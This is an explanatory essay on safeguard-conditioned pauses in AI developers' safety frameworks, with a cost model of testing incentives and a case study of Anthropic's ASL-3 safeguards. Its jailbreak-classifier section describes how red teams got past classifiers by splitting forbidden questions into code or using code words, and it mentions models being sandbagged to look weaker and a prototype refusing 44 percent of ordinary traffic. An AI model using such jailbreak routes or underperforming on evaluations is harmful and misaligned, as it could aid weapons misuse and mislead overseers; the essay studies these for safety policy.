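# How safeguard-conditioned pauses affect AI developers' testing and safety investment

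## What a safeguard-conditioned pause is

A safeguard-conditioned pause is a halt to the training, internal use or release of an artificial intelligence (AI) model until its developer has the required safeguards in place. It is a type of if-then commitment, a promise to have specified safeguards in place if a model has a specified dangerous capability. Developers publish these commitments in safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that worry them, how they test for those capabilities and what protections they will add. The first frameworks were voluntary. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish one, as Anthropic (2026) noted.

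METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, developed the idea in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that each developer state what level of capability it could handle with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improved. METR hoped to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought fears about AI were premature, since a developer would stop if tests showed danger and otherwise continue. It expected voluntary promises to be insufficient and offered them as a first step before regulation.

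Anthropic (2023), advised by METR, published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's own proposal appeared. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, according to its *Frontier Safety* page. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea, explained the general logic of if-then commitments in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR later counted twelve companies with published policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, as Firstpost reported, so its earlier rules show the original design rather than its current policy.

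### Thresholds and tests

Before training a model with a strong grasp of biology, a developer first names a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which it must apply stronger safeguards. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last major version to include a pause, a model reached one such threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

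"Significantly help" leaves a good deal to judgement. Karnofsky sketched a more precise threshold, based on an attacker with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. A model crosses it if its advice gives that person a substantial chance (say, more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Either way, the developer writes the threshold. At Anthropic, the board of directors had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a second governing body.

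The next step is testing. Anthropic's 2025 rules called for a full round of tests when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. A model met that standard if its effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, had risen fourfold, or if it had gained six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques. Staff then had to map the ways an attacker might use the model, test the relevant skills, and forecast whether the results would change before the next round.

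Asking a finished chatbot about weapons is a poor test of what it knows, because developers train models to refuse such questions. Testers therefore rely on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to get the best performance a model can give. Anthropic committed to testing versions of the model without safety training, and to accounting for the possibility that someone would steal the weights (the model's numerical parameters) and retrain them. Elicitation has no natural stopping point, so the developer decides when to stop, even though another month of skilled work may reveal an ability that earlier work missed.

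Karnofsky described the ideal experiment for finding out whether a model helps novices build a weapon: give determined novices basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and see whether they do better than a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, but testers can approximate it with volunteers who do laboratory work on a pathogen that does not spread between humans. Such studies are slow and expensive, and most tests are much simpler, often consisting of questions about biology and chemistry that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these questions is unlikely to give a terrorist useful advice, but a high score doesn't show that a model could, because it may only reflect textbook knowledge.

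Tests also take time, and training may continue while they run. Anthropic's first policy therefore included a buffer. The company would design its tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it estimated a model would become dangerous, and would repeat them at every fourfold increase. A model that just missed triggering one test would have at most four times the effective compute by the next, which is still below the danger point by a factor of 1.5. This calculation holds only if the developer can predict how dangerous skills grow with compute. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not give confident predictions. It said it had relied on observation and rough estimates instead.

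### Who decides, and who has to prove what

After testing, someone has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. At Anthropic, staff compiled a report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final decision. If they chose to release the model, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust first. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a similar arrangement, in which a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides.

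The developer writes the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results. If it concludes that its model could help someone build a biological weapon, it has to finish the safeguards, and it may also have to delay a product or restrict what customers can do. METR and Karnofsky both saw the problem with this arrangement and wanted outside auditors to check the work. Karnofsky thought the scheme's long-run success would probably depend on them.

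Pause rules also differ in what happens when tests are inconclusive. One kind of rule stops a model only when the developer finds danger. The wording of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 is closer to this kind, since the company promises not to deploy models that reach its High threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. (OpenAI has been rewriting that document since August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).) The other kind stops a model unless the developer can rule danger out. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, which took this form, the company had to make a positive case that the model was far enough below the threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it.

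A developer might test a model only with a multiple-choice virology quiz and get a middling result. Under the first rule, it may release the model because it has found no danger. Every extra test would add to the risk of a pause, so this rule discourages testing. The second rule requires the developer to rule danger out, and the quiz is weak evidence for that, so the developer needs the stronger safeguards. This rule encourages thorough testing because that is the only honest way to avoid them.

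The second rule is less strict in practice than it sounds, for two reasons. First, Anthropic asked only that the model be unlikely to reach the threshold "absent surprising advances" in techniques that outsiders could easily use. Karnofsky pointed out that it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous capability completely, because someone may later find a better way to elicit it. Every model would therefore count as dangerous if the rule were taken literally. Second, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still judged whether the company had made its case.

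### Safeguards and the halt

If the developer decides that its model has crossed the threshold, or cannot show that it hasn't, it must check its safeguards, the measures that keep a dangerous capability from causing harm. For biological weapons, there are two kinds. Deployment safeguards, such as training the model to refuse or automatically filtering its answers, stop users from getting dangerous help. Security safeguards stop thieves from taking the weights, since anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals. Anthropic called the set of safeguards it required at its weapons threshold ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3).

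METR used the same example in 2023 to show how each gap leads to a different kind of pause. A developer that cannot stop users from extracting weapons advice must not deploy the model, even to its own staff. A developer that cannot protect the weights must secure them as well as it can and stop building more models with such capabilities until its security improves. OpenAI instead bases the timing of safeguards on the level of danger. A model at its High threshold needs them before release, while one at its Critical threshold, where AI could create entirely new routes to severe harm, also needs them during development.

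Developers judge whether deployment safeguards are good enough by using red teams, who act as attackers and try to break them. At Anthropic, the same two officials then decided whether the safeguards met the standard. The model could go ahead if they did and if further tests confirmed that it did not need the next level up.

If the safeguards fell short, the 2025 policy let Anthropic avoid an outright stop by using interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking the model's answers or switching to a weaker model on biology questions. If those failed, it had to withdraw the model or, where security was the problem, delete the weights. It also had to pause training of any model at least as capable as the one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was ready. Anthropic thought the harsher measures "should rarely be necessary", but it had promised in 2023 to manage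 its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause.

Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind also allowed themselves to reconsider their tests. Under Anthropic's first policy, if a model triggered a test, the company would pause training and examine whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it could write new tests, update the policy and resume training. Google DeepMind's first framework, as Karnofsky quoted it, said that if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment "or implement additional protocols", which might be more precise tests. This flexibility is reasonable because early tests are crude, and a false alarm could stall a harmless model for months. But METR (2024) warned that developers who revise their tests after a model crosses a threshold may face "intense pressures" to build new ones that produce the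 results they want.

The last way out is the escape clause, which lets a developer relax its commitments if competitors do not match them. Without one, a careful company might stop while its competitors continued. Under the strict version METR suggested, a developer could continue only if it believed that the risks from others' work were unacceptably high and had exhausted other means of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It also had to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy let the company relax its commitments only in an "extreme emergency", giving the example of a reckless rogue state. Under Karnofsky's short and much looser paraphrase, a company might stop complying if a rival outside the scheme was close to building a more capable model. Because rivals overtake one another every few months,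 that condition could hold much of the time.

### Two predictions about developers

Supporters hoped these commitments would encourage safety work as well as catch dangerous models. When Anthropic announced its policy in 2023, it wrote that the prospect of a pause "directly incentivizes us to solve the necessary safety issues", because solving them would let it continue scaling. If other companies adopted the same standard, they would compete to have the best safeguards. Karnofsky added that a company that expects dangerous capabilities in a certain number of years can work backwards from that date and hire security and safety staff in time.

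Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, gave the fullest version of the argument in *RSPs are pauses done right* (October 2023). He described a path on which companies first promise to stop at certain capability levels, and governments then turn the promises into law. Once models become capable of seizing control from humans, a company may scale further only if it can show that it understands what is going on inside them. Companies that cannot do this have to stop, "forcing a reroute of resources from scaling to interpretability", the study of models' inner workings. The companies most eager to build the next model would therefore spend the most on this research.

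Hubinger also thought that such promises would be easy to obtain, because the strictest terms apply only to future models and companies give up possible future revenue more readily than present revenue. That is plausible, but the company would still have to give up that revenue later, when it has a finished or half-finished model to sell.

The argument depends on tests that work. Hubinger considered reliable capability testing "mostly a solved problem in theory" that needed good implementation. He also asked for evidence that companies would not sandbag the tests by deliberately making the model look weaker than it is, such as a commitment to use an external auditor. Commenters on the essay replied that the pause itself would hinder good implementation. One wrote that the testing team "may have an incentive to find fewer dangerous capabilities than possible", because each finding could bring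 delay, public criticism and lost revenue. On this view, an outside auditor might not help much if the company could pick a friendly or inexperienced one.

Another commenter disputed Anthropic's claim about incentives, arguing that the policy rewards a company for meeting its written conditions, and that a company can meet them and still be wrong about whether it has solved the underlying problem. A third reply challenged Hubinger's argument that dangerous capabilities tend to rise together, so it hardly matters which ones a company measures. Once a company needs to pass particular tests, the commenter wrote, it will work to suppress the skills they measure, and those skills will stop being a good guide to the rest.

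These exchanges yield two predictions to check against what companies did. Supporters predict that a developer facing a pause will build safeguards earlier, and spend more on them, than it otherwise would. Critics predict that it will cut its search effort (the time, money, skill and elicitation it puts into looking for dangerous capabilities), interpret its results leniently, or change the rule. Both could be true of the same company at the same time. A developer might build excellent filters against biological weapons because it knows they will be ready in time, but search much less hard for a capability it doesn't know how to contain.

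## What a developer gains and loses by finding a dangerous capability

Supporters and critics of pause rules make different predictions, but both sets of predictions depend on how much testing and safeguards cost a developer and how much they save. A small cost model shows when each choice is cheapest. All its numbers are illustrative, and the real ones probably differ a lot between companies.

### The assumptions

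A developer about to release an AI model thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the model is past a capability threshold. Light testing costs $1 million and detects a dangerous model 40 percent of the time. Thorough testing costs $5 million and detects one 90 percent of the time. Neither produces false alarms.

The developer has promised to halt if it finds the capability before the safeguards are ready. Such a finding would cost it $360 million: 60 days of delay at $5 million a day, plus $60 million to build the safeguards. If it built them in advance for the same $60 million, a finding would cost only a further $25 million, perhaps for a five-day delay while staff check that the safeguards are strong enough.

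If testing misses the danger, the developer releases the model, at an expected cost to itself of $100 million without safeguards and $10 million with them. The $100 million is an average over possible outcomes, most of them harmless. For example, it could reflect a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that costs the developer $100 billion.

Theory gives some support to the idea that five times the money catches only about twice as many dangerous models. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, imagine tests spread along a scale of danger, each with some chance of detecting what it tests for. The chance of noticing that a model has crossed a threshold is then 1 − e<sup>−S</sup>, where S is the total sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the model's true level of danger. A 40 percent chance of detection needs an S of about 0.5, and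 a 90 percent chance needs about 2.3, or 4.5 times as much. The formula also implies that a model only just past the threshold is the hardest to catch, because few tests fall in the gap.

### When only a finding stops the model

The expected cost of each choice is the price of the tests and any early safeguards, plus the average cost of finding a danger and of missing one. In millions of dollars:

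| Choice | Tests | Early safeguards | Finding a danger | Missing a danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early safeguards, light testing | 1 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.4 × 360 = 43.2 | 0.3 × 0.6 × 100 = 18 | **62.2** |
| No early safeguards, thorough testing | 5 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.9 × 360 = 97.2 | 0.3 × 0.1 × 100 = 3 | **105.2** |
| Early safeguards, light testing | 1 | 60 | 0.3 × 0.4 × 25 = 3 | 0.3 × 0.6 × 10 = 1.8 | **65.8** |
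| Early safeguards, thorough testing | 5 | 60 | 0.3 × 0.9 × 25 = 6.75 | 0.3 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.3 | **72.05** |

In the table, at least light testing is compulsory. Given that minimum, the developer does best by building nothing in advance and testing lightly, as critics predict. Not testing at all would cost it even less, 0.3 × 100 = $30 million, so a pause rule without a compulsory minimum gives this developer no reason to test.

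Skipping early safeguards saves the developer only $3.6 million, so the case against them is weak. The developer would build them early if it put the chance of danger at 32 percent instead of 30, or if it expected a halt to last more than 66 days instead of 60. Supporters are right that the threat of a long halt can bring safeguard work forward.

The case against thorough testing is much stronger, at least for a developer without safeguards. Moving from light to thorough testing costs it an extra $43 million. The tests themselves add $4 million. They also raise the chance of finding a dangerous capability by 15 percentage points, which adds $54 million in expected delay and building costs, but they reduce the expected cost of a miss by $15 million. With early safeguards, the same move costs $6.25 million in total, because a finding is less expensive.

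Early safeguards therefore reduce the cost of thorough testing, and they are worth more to a developer that tests thoroughly. If an outsider guarantees thorough testing, the developer faces a cost of $105.2 million without early safeguards and $72.05 million with them, so it builds them early. A developer that chooses its own tests can avoid both costs.

### When the developer must clear the model

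Suppose the rule changes, so that a model without safeguards must halt unless thorough testing clears it. Light testing can no longer get the model released. A developer that tests lightly and has no safeguards pays $1 million for the tests and then $360 million for a certain halt, or $361 million in total. (This leaves out the small risk that remains after it builds the safeguards, which would add less than $2 million.)

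Thorough testing without early safeguards still costs $105.2 million, since most models pass and go ahead. But it is now cheaper to build the safeguards early and not test, which costs 60 + (0.3 × 10) = $63 million. Adding either kind of testing to those safeguards would cost more. Under this rule, the developer therefore builds the safeguards but no longer has a reason to test.

A rule of this kind encourages thorough testing only when safeguards are expensive. In the cost model, testing before building safeguards is cheaper only if they cost more than about $118 million. Below that price, a developer can save money by treating its model as dangerous without testing it. This resembles precautionary activation, the practice of applying stronger safeguards without deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold. The safeguards still protect the public, but nobody learns how dangerous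 the model is or whether it needs stronger ones.

### What a missed danger costs the developer

Many of these results depend on the $100 million that an undetected dangerous model costs a developer without safeguards. Under the original rule, light testing without safeguards costs $44.2 million plus 18 percent of that figure. Light testing with early safeguards costs $65.8 million, so it becomes the cheaper option if the figure rises modestly, to above $120 million.

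Thorough testing costs $4 million more than light testing and catches a danger in an extra 15 percent of cases, so it pays only if missing a danger costs the developer at least about $27 million more than finding it (4 ÷ 0.15). Without early safeguards, finding a danger costs $360 million, so missing one must cost at least about $387 million for thorough testing to pay. Early safeguards reduce the cost of finding a danger to $25 million, so thorough testing pays if missing one would cost more than about $52 million despite the safeguards.

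A developer that can build safeguards would do so long before the figure reached $387 million. The higher break-even point matters mainly for capabilities that a developer doesn't know how to contain. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, it said it had met the ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost, but that the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible to implement without collective action. Holden Karnofsky, who had joined the company and led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that protection against state-backed attackers could require a pause of years. He feared that declaring that a model had passed one of the higher thresholds could be "extremely damaging to the company". At $5 million a day, even a one-year pause costs more than $1.8 billion, so thorough testing would pay off only if missing a dangerous capability cost more than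 that.

Liability is one way to make missing a dangerous capability more expensive for a developer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives that companies will check their AI systems less than is best for society whenever liability is imperfect. This is because each company pays the whole cost of its own checks, while much of the benefit, such as better tools and shared safety knowledge, goes to others.

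Liability for catastrophes is bound to be imperfect because a company cannot pay more than it has. Lawfare, a legal and security publication, calls this AI's judgment-proof problem. If the $100 million represents a 1 in 1,000 chance of $100 billion in damage, a developer worth $30 billion stands to lose only $30 million in expectation. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that the kind of liability matters. Under strict liability, a company pays however careful it was, so a developer that a disaster would bankrupt anyway gains nothing by making the disaster smaller. Under negligence, extra care gives the developer some chance of not having to pay.

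Liability can also discourage testing. In the cost model, missing a danger is the expensive mistake, but a court may be harsher on a company that knew about a danger and went ahead than on one that missed it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes a warning from a lawyers' guide that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a design problem may later implicate the company. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage AI developers from investigating new risks, and finds this especially worrying because society relies on those companies to discover them.

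One response is to give companies that report risks some legal protection through safe harbours, as participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested. Another is to penalize weak testing. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that harm someone after failing to employ independent evaluators. In the cost model, an expected penalty of about $55 million for each danger missed after light testing would make early safeguards with thorough testing the cheapest choice.

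Ramakrishnan cites empirical work suggesting that companies fear the bad publicity from a lawsuit more than the money they might lose in it. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that a promise to pause adds to this pressure, because a company that then releases a model without adequate safeguards attracts scrutiny from the public and possibly regulators. The promise may therefore make it worse for a developer to miss a dangerous capability, as well as to find one. But the public would probably blame a company more for knowingly breaking its promise than for missing a danger after weak tests, so this pressure may encourage better safeguards more than better testing.

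Some staff also care about harm to people outside the company, whether or not the company would pay for it. Suppose they put the chance of a $100 billion disaster at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. They would then count a miss as a $1 billion loss, or $100 million if safeguards prevent nine-tenths of the harm. Early safeguards with thorough testing become the cheapest choice at $74.75 million, compared with $82 million for early safeguards with light testing. A company run by such people would do what supporters hope if it could build the safeguards.

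Karnofsky's account suggests that concern about harm is not always enough. He believes many people at Anthropic genuinely try to reduce risk, and he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. But he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the more dangerous capabilities, partly because he expected that one company halting would do the public little good. If a rival will soon release a similar model, even a conscientious employee may think that finding a dangerous capability prevents little harm.

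### What the cost model leaves out

Competition can also make a pause more expensive. The cost model assumes $5 million a day, but customers who leave during a pause may not come back, and Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. If each day of delay cost $10 million, light testing would cost $98.2 million without safeguards and $68.8 million with early safeguards, which would give developers a strong reason to build safeguards early. A developer that could not do so would have a strong reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since the extra cost of thorough testing would roughly double, from $43 million to $88 million.

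Test results can also affect competition between developers. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) points out that dangerous capabilities often go along with general ability, so a published result may show competitors that they are falling behind and lead them to sacrifice safety to catch up. Bova and colleagues name this competition and uncertainty about how fast capabilities will grow as the two main causes of poor testing.

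The cost model also covers only one release, although developers release new models every few months and can reuse much of their safeguard work. Suppose there are two releases with the same odds, and the safeguards carry over at no extra cost. With light testing both times, building early costs $65.8 million for the first release and $5.8 million for the second. The total is $71.6 million, compared with about $117.6 million for waiting for a finding. This saving of about $46 million is much larger than any in the single-release table, which suggests that the table understates the case for early safeguards. The second release adds little incentive to test thoroughly, because light testing remains cheaper for both releases.

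Finally, a finding can be good publicity, because a developer that announces a dangerous capability also shows customers and investors that its model is powerful. If the safeguards are ready and the announcement is worth more than about $42 million to the developer, thorough testing costs less than light testing. The developer might then be tempted to exaggerate what it found.

### The duty to disclose and the incentive to learn

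Economists have studied a similar problem with ordinary products. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyses firms that can pay to learn how harmful their products are. If the law makes firms disclose what they learn, buyers are better informed about any risk a firm has discovered. But bad news then reduces the firm's sales, so fewer firms pay to find out.

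In an invented example, a product does either no harm or 4 units of harm to the average buyer, with equal probability. A simple demand curve gives the firm a profit of (10 − h)² ÷ 4 when buyers expect a harm of h. Under a duty to disclose, a firm that tests earns 25 if the product is harmless and 9 if it is harmful, for an average of 17. A firm that doesn't test earns 16, because buyers expect the average harm of 2. Testing is therefore worth 1 in expected profit.

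If firms may withhold test results, a firm that tests will announce good news and hide bad news. Buyers therefore become suspicious of silent firms, but they cannot tell whether a silent firm is hiding bad news or never tested. If two-thirds of firms test, buyers should expect a harm of 3 from a silent firm, which then earns 12.25. A firm that tests earns 25 if the news is good and 12.25 if it hides bad news, for an average of about 18.6, so testing is now worth about 6.4. A firm whose test costs 3 units would run it only if the law let it withhold the result.

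Polinsky and Shavell found that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, depending on whether the extra good news that firms discover and announce under voluntary disclosure outweighs the bad news they hide. The choice stops mattering if firms must compensate every victim, because buyers then don't need to know the risk. For AI catastrophes, that solution is limited by how much a developer can pay.

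A duty to pause resembles a duty to disclose because both apply to what a company knows, and the company decides how much to know. Removing the pause from the cost model shows the same effect. Suppose that a developer has made no promise to halt and can add safeguards for $60 million while it continues to sell the model. A finding then costs it $70 million, including the remaining risk, which is less than the $100 million cost of a miss. Thorough testing becomes its cheapest choice, at $26.9 million, compared with $27.4 million for light testing and $30 million for none. The promise to halt is what makes this developer prefer weaker tests. (The calculation ignores any harm that users do before the safeguards are ready, which is the harm a halt is meant to prevent.)

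The analogy understates the problem in one respect. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, a duty to disclose makes information about risk less valuable to a firm, but the firm can still use it to set a better price. If a rule halts a model only after a dangerous capability is found, the developer gains nothing from finding none, since it could have released the model anyway, and loses $360 million if it finds one. It may therefore prefer not to know, even if the tests are free. Buyers' suspicion also does little to encourage testing. Shoppers may avoid a product that could hurt them, but the victims of a biological attack may never have been customers of the company whose model helped the attacker.

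In another respect, the analogy is too pessimistic. The firms in Polinsky and Shavell's analysis cannot reduce the cost of bad news by preparing for it, but an AI developer can. If it builds safeguards early, finding a dangerous capability costs it $25 million instead of $360 million.

Polinsky and Shavell also noted that a duty to disclose would do no harm if the government could perfectly regulate how much firms learn, but that regulators know too little to do this well. American rules, for instance, required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one. Such a rule would be even harder to write for AI models, because a test that reveals everything one model can do may miss much of what the next one can.

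## How the rule can bring safeguard work forward

The cost model treats a developer as a single decision-maker that builds safeguards whenever they are worth the money. In a real company, safeguards need work from many teams with other priorities, so a safeguard can go unfinished even when everyone agrees it is worthwhile. Supporters hope that a pause rule will act as a forcing function, making the company finish work it would otherwise put off. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, a 2023 essay by a supporter, described the benefit as "creating urgency around key protective measures".

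### From a published rule to a finished safeguard

A company first publishes a safeguard requirement. It might promise, for example, that any model able to help a novice build a biological weapon will have strong protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The requirement has no deadline until staff forecast which model will reach that level of capability. The planned release date of that model then becomes the deadline.

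Publishing the requirement also creates common knowledge inside the company. Everyone knows the goal and knows that their colleagues know it. Without that knowledge, researchers might build a filter that the product team treats as one request among dozens. Karnofsky thinks most of the policy's force came from this common knowledge. The company's leaders had publicly backed the goal, so anyone whose decision put it at risk met resistance and might have to justify it to senior staff. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with many departments and took part in decisions that could weaken the safeguards.

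If the safeguards are late, the formal penalty is a delay to the model. The informal penalty is that the company looks bad, its leaders are annoyed, and the people responsible may get worse performance reviews. Karnofsky thinks the informal penalty is weaker than the threat of a halt but still strong enough to get a lot done. He says the original idea required only that a company would be embarrassed to miss a standard it had itself linked to safety, not that its commitments be ironclad. If he is right, the rule can motivate even staff who doubt that their employer would ever stop.

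### Building the ASL-3 safeguards

The best-documented case is Anthropic's preparation for ASL-3. In early 2025 the company concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the weapons threshold to need only its existing safeguards. But the model had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, and the company expected a model to approach or cross the threshold soon. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it decided to protect its next top model with the stronger safeguards, whether or not tests showed the model needed them. It wanted them ready before they became compulsory, and it wanted to start finding their faults. It released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold.

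The standard required Anthropic to make the model robust against persistent attempts at misuse. The company had to map the likely threats, build several layers of defence, have red teams attack them, fix new jailbreaks quickly and monitor how well the system worked. It also needed rules for relaxing restrictions on trusted users, and equivalent protection wherever other companies hosted its models.

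Biosecurity experts told Anthropic that making such a weapon takes a long time and often fails, so a novice would need a model's help repeatedly. The company therefore focused on universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the dangerous questions in a field, and worried less about a user extracting a single fact.

Its main defence was a pair of classifiers, which are language models trained to recognise harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the method that January and noted that the work was done as part of the company's RSP commitments. The researchers began with a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden content. It permitted explanations of school chemistry, for example, but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then wrote sample questions and answers for each category.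 The researchers translated and reworded these samples, added known jailbreak techniques, and trained the classifiers on the results.

The input classifier checks the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, and after each token (a word or part of a word) it estimates whether the whole answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set limit, the answer stops there.

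Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, by the researchers' estimate. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got answers to all ten, even though an answer counted if it had only half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict to sell.

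The researchers then trained a more lenient version, focused on chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. The study showed that one system could resist determined human attackers and that another was practical to use, but neither had passed both tests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that red teams later found four universal jailbreaks against a first-generation system, after an average of 27 hours' work. Some attackers split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces of computer code and told the model to reassemble it. Others told the model to answer in code words, which the output classifier could not interpret because it did not receive the question. Such tricks can also make the model less capable. Two of them reduced its score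 on a difficult science test from 74 percent, one to 49 percent and the other to 32 percent. The gap between those two results suggests that attackers might find a trick that reduces the model's capability less.

The successor system reads the question and answer together. To keep computing costs down, it screens every conversation with a linear probe, a simple calculation on signals the main model has already produced. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

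| System | Result of attacks | Refusals | Extra computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | No universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours | About 44% of traffic | Higher than the lenient version |
| Lenient first-generation version | 4.4% of automated attacks succeeded | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 23.7% |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | No universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours | 0.05% of traffic | About 1% |

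The figure of about 1 percent comes from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The red-team results are only roughly comparable, because the questions and rewards changed between programmes. Bounty participants may also be weaker than real attackers. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks against an intermediate version of the new system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

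Even a good classifier can't reliably block answers unless the company connects it properly to its products. In the first bug bounty, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the answer, but an engineering mistake let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

Much of the ASL-3 work was therefore coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into production systems, keep them fast and cheap to run, and update those systems whenever the classifiers changed. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers had blocked, and decided who should get an exemption. The company also had to make sure partners selling its models on other platforms ran the same protections. Many of the people involved were busy and had their own views about what was dangerous.

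Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached this level of robustness without something very much like the RSP. He says researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy. Without it, he thinks, only some teams would have taken jailbreaks seriously, and protection would have been weak. He also saw a lasting effect from the public report on the safeguards, because colleagues who considered weakening a safeguard often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He is much less sure that robustness deserved so much of the company's energy.

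### A mixed result on security

ASL-3 also required better protection for the model's weights. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls, many of them standard at other careful companies. For example, an employee who wanted access to the weights had to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission was temporary.

The most unusual measure was egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, the limits slow a theft enough to give the security team time to notice. In a hypothetical case, a thief limited to one megabyte a second would need more than 11 days to steal a one-terabyte file. The controls were still preliminary in May 2025, and the company had not yet reduced the limits to the level it wanted. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* calls the controls themselves a forcing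 function, because staff had to work out how data was leaving the company's systems before they could limit it.

Karnofsky credits the policy with a faster expansion of the security programme, which he considers good. He thinks the bandwidth controls were a reasonable bet, but he worries that focusing on them and on model weights led Anthropic to neglect many small, "unsexy" improvements that protect against a wider range of attacks. For instance, bandwidth controls may not stop someone from stealing customer data or research plans, because that doesn't require copying a huge file.

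Staff also disagreed about the target. Some thought that ASL-3 meant stopping even a technically skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights. Karnofsky considers that unrealistic in the time available. Others thought that such insiders were outside its scope, and he believes the company would probably have met that lower standard without the bandwidth controls. So one reading of the requirement was too hard to achieve and the other demanded little new work, which is a poor basis for deciding what to build first. (Anthropic later changed this part of the standard.)

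### Why preparation for ASL-4 and ASL-5 stalled

Anthropic's policy also had two higher levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, for models with more dangerous weapons knowledge or the ability to speed up AI research dramatically. The policy only outlined their safeguards, but people generally understood them to include protecting model weights from state-backed hackers. By early 2026, the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky says that the urgency and focus of the ASL-3 work had gone, even though the higher levels had a public requirement, an approximate date, an official in charge and a very large penalty.

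He saw no way to build such protection in time except by pausing for years or restricting the company's products almost as severely. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND said that its own highest security standard, designed to stop the most capable state attackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Staff could either attempt ambitious projects that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. An engineer working on ASL-3 could find out what had to be ready for the next release, but nobody could give a useful answer for ASL-4.

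Extending the cost model to allow for failed projects helps explain the loss of urgency. The prospect of a longer halt can justify early safeguard work that is unlikely to succeed if the work is inexpensive, but not necessarily if it is expensive. Suppose that an outsider guarantees thorough testing, and that early work on safeguards is worthless if it fails. At the original prices of $60 million for safeguards and $5 million for each of 60 days' delay, early work pays if it has at least a 64 percent chance of success. If the halt would last a year, a 12 percent chance is enough, because the delay would cost much more. But protection against state-backed hackers would surely cost more than $60 million. If it cost $500 million, early work would need an 80 percent chance of success, even with a year-long halt as the alternative.

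The calculation also assumes that the company would really halt. Karnofsky doesn't believe that any leading AI company would stop or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. If managers agree with him, they won't spend $500 million to avoid a halt they don't expect.

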